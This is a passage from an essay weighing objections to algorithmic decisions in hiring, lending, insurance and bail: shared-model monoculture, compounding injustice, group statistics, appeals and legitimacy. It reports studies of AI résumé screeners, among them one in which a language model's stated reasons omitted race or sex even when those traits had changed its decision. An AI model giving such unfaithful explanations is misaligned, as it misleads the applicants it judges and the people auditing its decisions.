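As the earlier example of three employers showed, sharing software can turn one wrongful rejection into a rejection everywhere. The contrast with independent recruiters is greater when there are more employers. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten:

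| Who decides | Share of qualified applicants each employer wrongly rejects | Chance that all ten reject this person |
|---|---|---|
| Ten recruiters with independent errors | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Two models with independent errors, five employers each | 20% | 1 in 25 |
| One shared model | 20% | 1 in 5 |
| One better shared model | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Every employer in the first three rows has the same false negative rate. That rate could also be the same for every group, so a fairness test of one employer's decisions would not detect the difference between these rows. The model in the last row makes half as many mistakes as the recruiters, but the applicant's risk of being rejected by every employer is about a million times higher.

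The philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-author Deborah Hellman object to algorithms that lead many employers to reject applicants by the same silly criterion, such as the font on a résumé. They call these systems "algorithmic leviathans", as Hedden and Raghavan recount in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Creel and Hellman do not think an employer wrongs an applicant merely by using a silly criterion. But when many employers use the same one, applicants can lose access to a whole field of work, and a silly criterion cannot justify such a serious harm. The objection applies even if the people shut out have no race or sex in common.

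The best evidence about software in use comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined its recommendations on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software recommended against 41.8% of applicants. If each recommendation had been independent, about 3% of the people who applied to four positions would have received negative recommendations for all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received negative recommendations for all ten.

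Applying more widely would have helped. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the company's models, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But an applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Some of this agreement may be justified, because if the games predict job performance, a weak candidate should expect many rejections. The study did not test whether they do. Bommasani and colleagues also found that employers' rejections in the 83,000-application experiment described earlier overlapped about as much as chance predicts. That comparison is limited because the experimenters had made their invented applicants equally attractive, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject.

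Language models also make similar mistakes, even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job. The models tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction, and this tendency was stronger among the more accurate models. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

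In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates. After post-training, the share of candidates that at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of this increase came from agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. If the models had agreed perfectly, they would have rejected half of the candidates, because each choice was between two people and only one could be chosen.

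But all ten post-trained models favoured younger candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. They shut out 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones, so an older applicant could not escape the bias by applying to an employer with a different supplier. The profiles in this experiment were much shorter than real résumés, and the models were fairly small, so commercial systems may behave differently.

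Not every arbitrary error accumulates this way. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that four language models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it appeared second. When it appeared first, two of the models picked the weaker one more than half the time. But an applicant whose résumé appears first in one employer's comparison may appear second in another's, so this error need not harm the same person everywhere.

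Hedden and Raghavan reply that employers do not reduce the number of jobs by sharing a model. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job however the employers rank them. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so rejection by one does not mean rejection by all. With many rankings, someone who comes second on every list can still end up without a job if each employer has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find in one shared ranking than in 90 separate ones.

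Sharing a model may even help some applicants. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, people who found work got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, because the best candidates had several offers to choose from. The shared model also gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere. Making 30 applications instead of one doubled a person's chance of a job under the shared model, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random.

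This reply works for jobs but not for decisions such as loans, where the number available is not fixed in the same way. If ten banks use one model that wrongly refuses 20% of reliable borrowers, those borrowers may get no loan at all, and no one else necessarily gets one in their place. It also matters who is left without a job. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent model to change its rankings as people gain credentials and experience, but someone every employer rejects cannot gain recent experience.

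Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more convincing: a shared algorithm wastes information. Two recruiters who judge independently can correct each other's mistakes. In a theoretical model they describe, each of two firms does better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but if both switch, they can hire worse people overall than if both had kept their own methods. One solution is to average the scores of many algorithms, though Hedden and Raghavan are not sure this is practical.

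The risk of exclusion is a reason to set conditions on a shared model rather than ban it. Creel favours adding some randomness. In the example with one shared model and a 20% error rate, suppose each employer also interviews a random tenth of the people the model rejects. A wrongly rejected person then has a 35% chance of getting no interview from any of the ten employers, so the share of qualified applicants shut out everywhere falls from 20% to 7%. This requires extra interviews, many with unsuitable people.

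Human recruiters who decide separately largely avoid excluding the same person everywhere, but a centralised human bureaucracy can do so without any software, for example through a national examination or an industry blacklist.

### Building on past wrongs

A prediction can be accurate and still make someone worse off because of an injustice they suffered. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) imagines Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more for life insurance. The insurer uses abuse it did not commit as its reason for making her worse off. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*.

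A decision-maker can also do this without knowing about a wrong, by relying on its effects. In another of Hellman's examples, Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The data about Amy and Aliyah are correct, so better data would not resolve their complaint, and neither would equal error rates.

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, which other reasons can outweigh. How easily they outweigh it depends partly on how much it would cost to avoid compounding the injustice. Suppose 1 in 100 customers is in Amy's position and would pay $400 a year under risk-based pricing, while everyone else would pay $100. Charging everyone $103 would raise the same money, so the other customers would each pay only $3 more to keep abused women from being charged extra because of their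 abuse. Hiring Aliyah for a job she cannot yet do might cost much more, although an employer that can afford to train her has a weaker reason to reject her.

Sandra Mayson offers the best reply, arguing that all prediction, by people or machines, carries the past into the future. A judge who asks whether a defendant has a job and a fixed address is also relying on facts that past discrimination may have shaped. Replacing the machine with the judge would not end this reliance and would make it harder to see. Hellman accepts much of this. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, Hellman thinks that people and algorithms both compound injustice, but that algorithms can do it on a new scale.

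The reply leaves out another difference. A recruiter who judges skills from a short conversation will sometimes overrate someone like Aliyah and hire her. A model that measures skills precisely will make that mistake less often, so it will be more accurate than the recruiter and leave more victims of bad schools without work. A machine can do better than people on a list of measures partly because it detects the effects of injustice more reliably.

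Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks the main problem is that accurate selection reproduces inequality between groups such as races. Once employers expect less of a group, for example, its members have less reason to invest in skills, and the expectation comes true. Where members live near each other and rely on the same networks, each person's failure also reduces the others' opportunities. These harms would follow even if an employer could predict perfectly who would do best and always chose those people.

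On Hellman's view, Amy has a complaint because of what happened to her, regardless of how the insurer's prices affect women as a group. On Eidelson's view, by contrast, the employer should consider how its choices will affect the pattern of inequality, and each applicant's history matters less. A machine that narrowed the gap in hiring rates would partly meet Eidelson's concern, but it could still compound the injustice to Aliyah.

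Both arguments are reasons against a decision, but neither rules it out, and both apply to human officials as much as to machines. They can support narrower rules, such as a ban on insurers using records of domestic abuse. Compliance with such a rule is easier to check when a machine makes the decision, provided investigators also look for other data that reveal the abuse.

### Judging a person by what others did

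A defendant with a score of 0.8 may object that the court is jailing him for what other people did. Of every 100 people with that score, 20 would not reoffend, and the score does not show whether he is one of them. He cannot challenge the behaviour of strangers as he could challenge evidence about himself. In the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, Eric Loomis similarly argued that the court's use of group data violated his right to an individualized sentence.

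The usual reply is that human judgement also generalises. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job is relying on how other employed defendants behaved, and a recruiter who prefers graduates is relying on how past employees performed. Anyone who predicts from experience has to assume, to some extent, that similar people behave alike. A model that uses fifty relevant facts about a person may also treat that person more individually than a tired official who looks at three.

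Unlike a model, people can notice a fact nobody planned for. If a defendant missed his last hearing because he was in hospital, a judge can ignore the absence, but a model with no place to record the reason will count the absence against him. Few people seem to use this ability well, though. Narayanan cites a 2023 study in which only 10% of judges did better than an algorithm when they overruled it, and those judges apparently did so by using information the algorithm lacked.

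Human bureaucracies often give up the advantage too. Narayanan describes how Viana Ferguson, then a Facebook moderator, objected to a post whose caption implied that the Black child in a white family's photo was the family's pet. Her manager would not remove the post, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together.

So this objection supports a requirement that someone be able to consider relevant facts the form left out, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It does not favour people over machines in general. The requirement is more important for decisions about jail than for decisions about car insurance prices. Statistics about other people may be a good enough reason to charge a driver more, but a court that locks someone up owes that person more effort to find out whether the statistics fit their case.

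### Reasons, appeals and the right to a human decision

When someone loses a benefit or is refused a loan, an explanation might reveal that the decision relied on a forbidden reason, such as race, or on a bankruptcy that belongs to somebody else with the same name. It might also tell the person what to change before applying again. An appeal lets the person act on what they learn. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people can still leave those it harms without an explanation or an appeal, as happened to Tammy Dobbs under Arkansas's home-care software.

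Some critics go further and claim a right to have a human being decide. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, restricted important decisions based solely on automated processing. In many of the cases where it allowed such decisions, it let people ask for human intervention. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq found the case for such a right weak. He would prefer a right to a machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality. A human being may not provide an accurate decision or a fair hearing.

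Researchers also disagree about whether people should demand better explanations from machines than from officials. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that doing so is often a double standard, because human reasoning is hidden too. A loan officer can give a sensible reason for a refusal without knowing what really caused it. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that higher standards of transparency for algorithms are justified in some situations.

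One way to settle much of this dispute is to hold people and machines to the same standard, based on what a rejected person must be able to do. Suppose she must be able to find out which facts counted against her, correct any errors in them, and have the decision reconsidered by someone with the power to change it. An official may meet that standard by answering her questions at a desk. A bank that uses software may have to do more to meet it, such as keeping records, testing how the result would change with different facts, and employing staff to hear appeals.

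A fluent explanation can leave out a factor that affected the decision. In the hiring experiments described earlier, a language model's stated reasons never mentioned race or sex, even when changing one of them had changed its decision. The test of any explanation, from a person or a machine, is whether changing the stated reason would change the result.

Narayanan reports that developers and their customers resist providing appeals and explanations because these require staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to buy the software. Some companies sell a product as fully automatic, then point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision when it goes wrong. In the Netherlands, the scandal over false accusations of childcare benefits fraud led the cabinet to resign in 2021. Automated accusations of welfare fraud elsewhere have also relied on faulty data and left people unable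 to appeal.

Appeals need not use up all the savings from automation. If software saves a lender $50 per application, and one application in ten leads to a $200 review, the lender still saves $30 per application on average. An institution that says it cannot afford any appeals should have to show its figures.

Using a machine for serious decisions therefore requires giving people reasons and a way to appeal. This requirement is strict, and it applies equally to human bureaucracies, many of which also fail it. If an agency's caseworkers already hear appeals properly, the agency has a good reason to refuse a more accurate machine that would end them, at least until it has worked out how many errors the appeals correct.

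### Whether the practice itself is legitimate

The most radical objection is that nobody should make certain decisions by prediction, however fair. Narayanan, for example, objects to jailing people before trial for crimes they have not committed. Critics of such detention say it fails to respect defendants as people who can choose to obey the law.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan extend the criticism to many systems that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. They argue that such systems share faults that are hard to repair, and that developers should have to show that a system is legitimate before anyone uses it. One fault is that a good prediction may not identify the right response. Narayanan gives the example of two students likely to leave college, one who is struggling with the work and one who plans to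 start a company. A perfect predictor would flag both, but extra teaching would help only the first.

Another objection is that programmers may end up choosing the goal. Officials often work out their priorities while comparing particular policies, but a developer has to set an algorithm's goal in advance. If nobody else decides, the programmers may choose whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating organ transplants have put utilitarian aims, such as adding the most years of life, ahead of who deserves an organ, apparently without much public debate. This is a reason to have an accountable body choose the goal openly. Human agencies also change priorities quietly, so the same condition should apply to them.

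There is some evidence that detention fails even at its own goal of preventing harm. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending varying lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous.

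Under the threshold formula from the first section, if jailing a harmless person does nine times as much harm as releasing a dangerous one, a court should detain only people whose risk is above 90%. Chouldechova cites estimates that instead treat a missed offender as worse than a false alarm. A survey cannot settle which weighting is right. But if Stevenson and Mayson are right, most detention by judges is unjustified too, since judges are unlikely to identify extreme risks more reliably than the best tools.

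Some critics also worry that a fairness test can make a bad practice look respectable. In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, Keswani and Celis (2024) argue that fairness constraints on predictive policing or risk assessment can legitimize these tools without changing the structures behind inequality. They compare this with "colourblind" policies, which formally treat everyone alike and ignore the advantages some groups have built up over generations.

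Hiring software, whose sellers advertise bias audits, may be another example. Employers use automated games and video interviews mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build the tests. Narayanan considers it demeaning to make applicants perform for a machine that may not measure anything relevant. This burden falls mainly on people with low incomes, which an audit comparing groups within one employer's applicants will not reveal.

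It is hard to know how much damage this kind of reassurance does. Narayanan notes that scholars often claim small improvements prevent deeper reform, but admits that the claim is difficult to test. Reform could also become more likely if, for example, the New York bail study persuaded a legislature that its courts jail too many people.

Defenders of prediction reply that abolishing it would also harm people. If a court rejects a better machine but keeps its judges, they will jail more harmless people than the machine would have. Ending detention by prediction altogether would spare those people, but some of the defendants released would hurt someone. A child-protection agency that stopped predicting risk would still have to decide which reports to investigate first, and some children would suffer if it chose badly.

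This reply does not make every practice legitimate, but it means that an abolitionist has to say what should replace the prediction and who would be worse off as a result. The answer is easy for some decisions. A company that cannot show that its video test predicts job performance could drop the test and choose at random among qualified applicants, and it would have no evidence that it was hiring worse people. The answer is much harder when the prediction is about violent crime.

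Of these objections, only the one to the practice itself could rule out using a machine altogether, and if it succeeds, it also rules out people making the same decision in the same way. The worry about false respectability is a weaker objection to a machine because more honest certificates can partly address it. For example, a certificate for a bail tool could state which error rates the auditor compared and that the auditor did not examine whether the court should detain people for predicted crimes.
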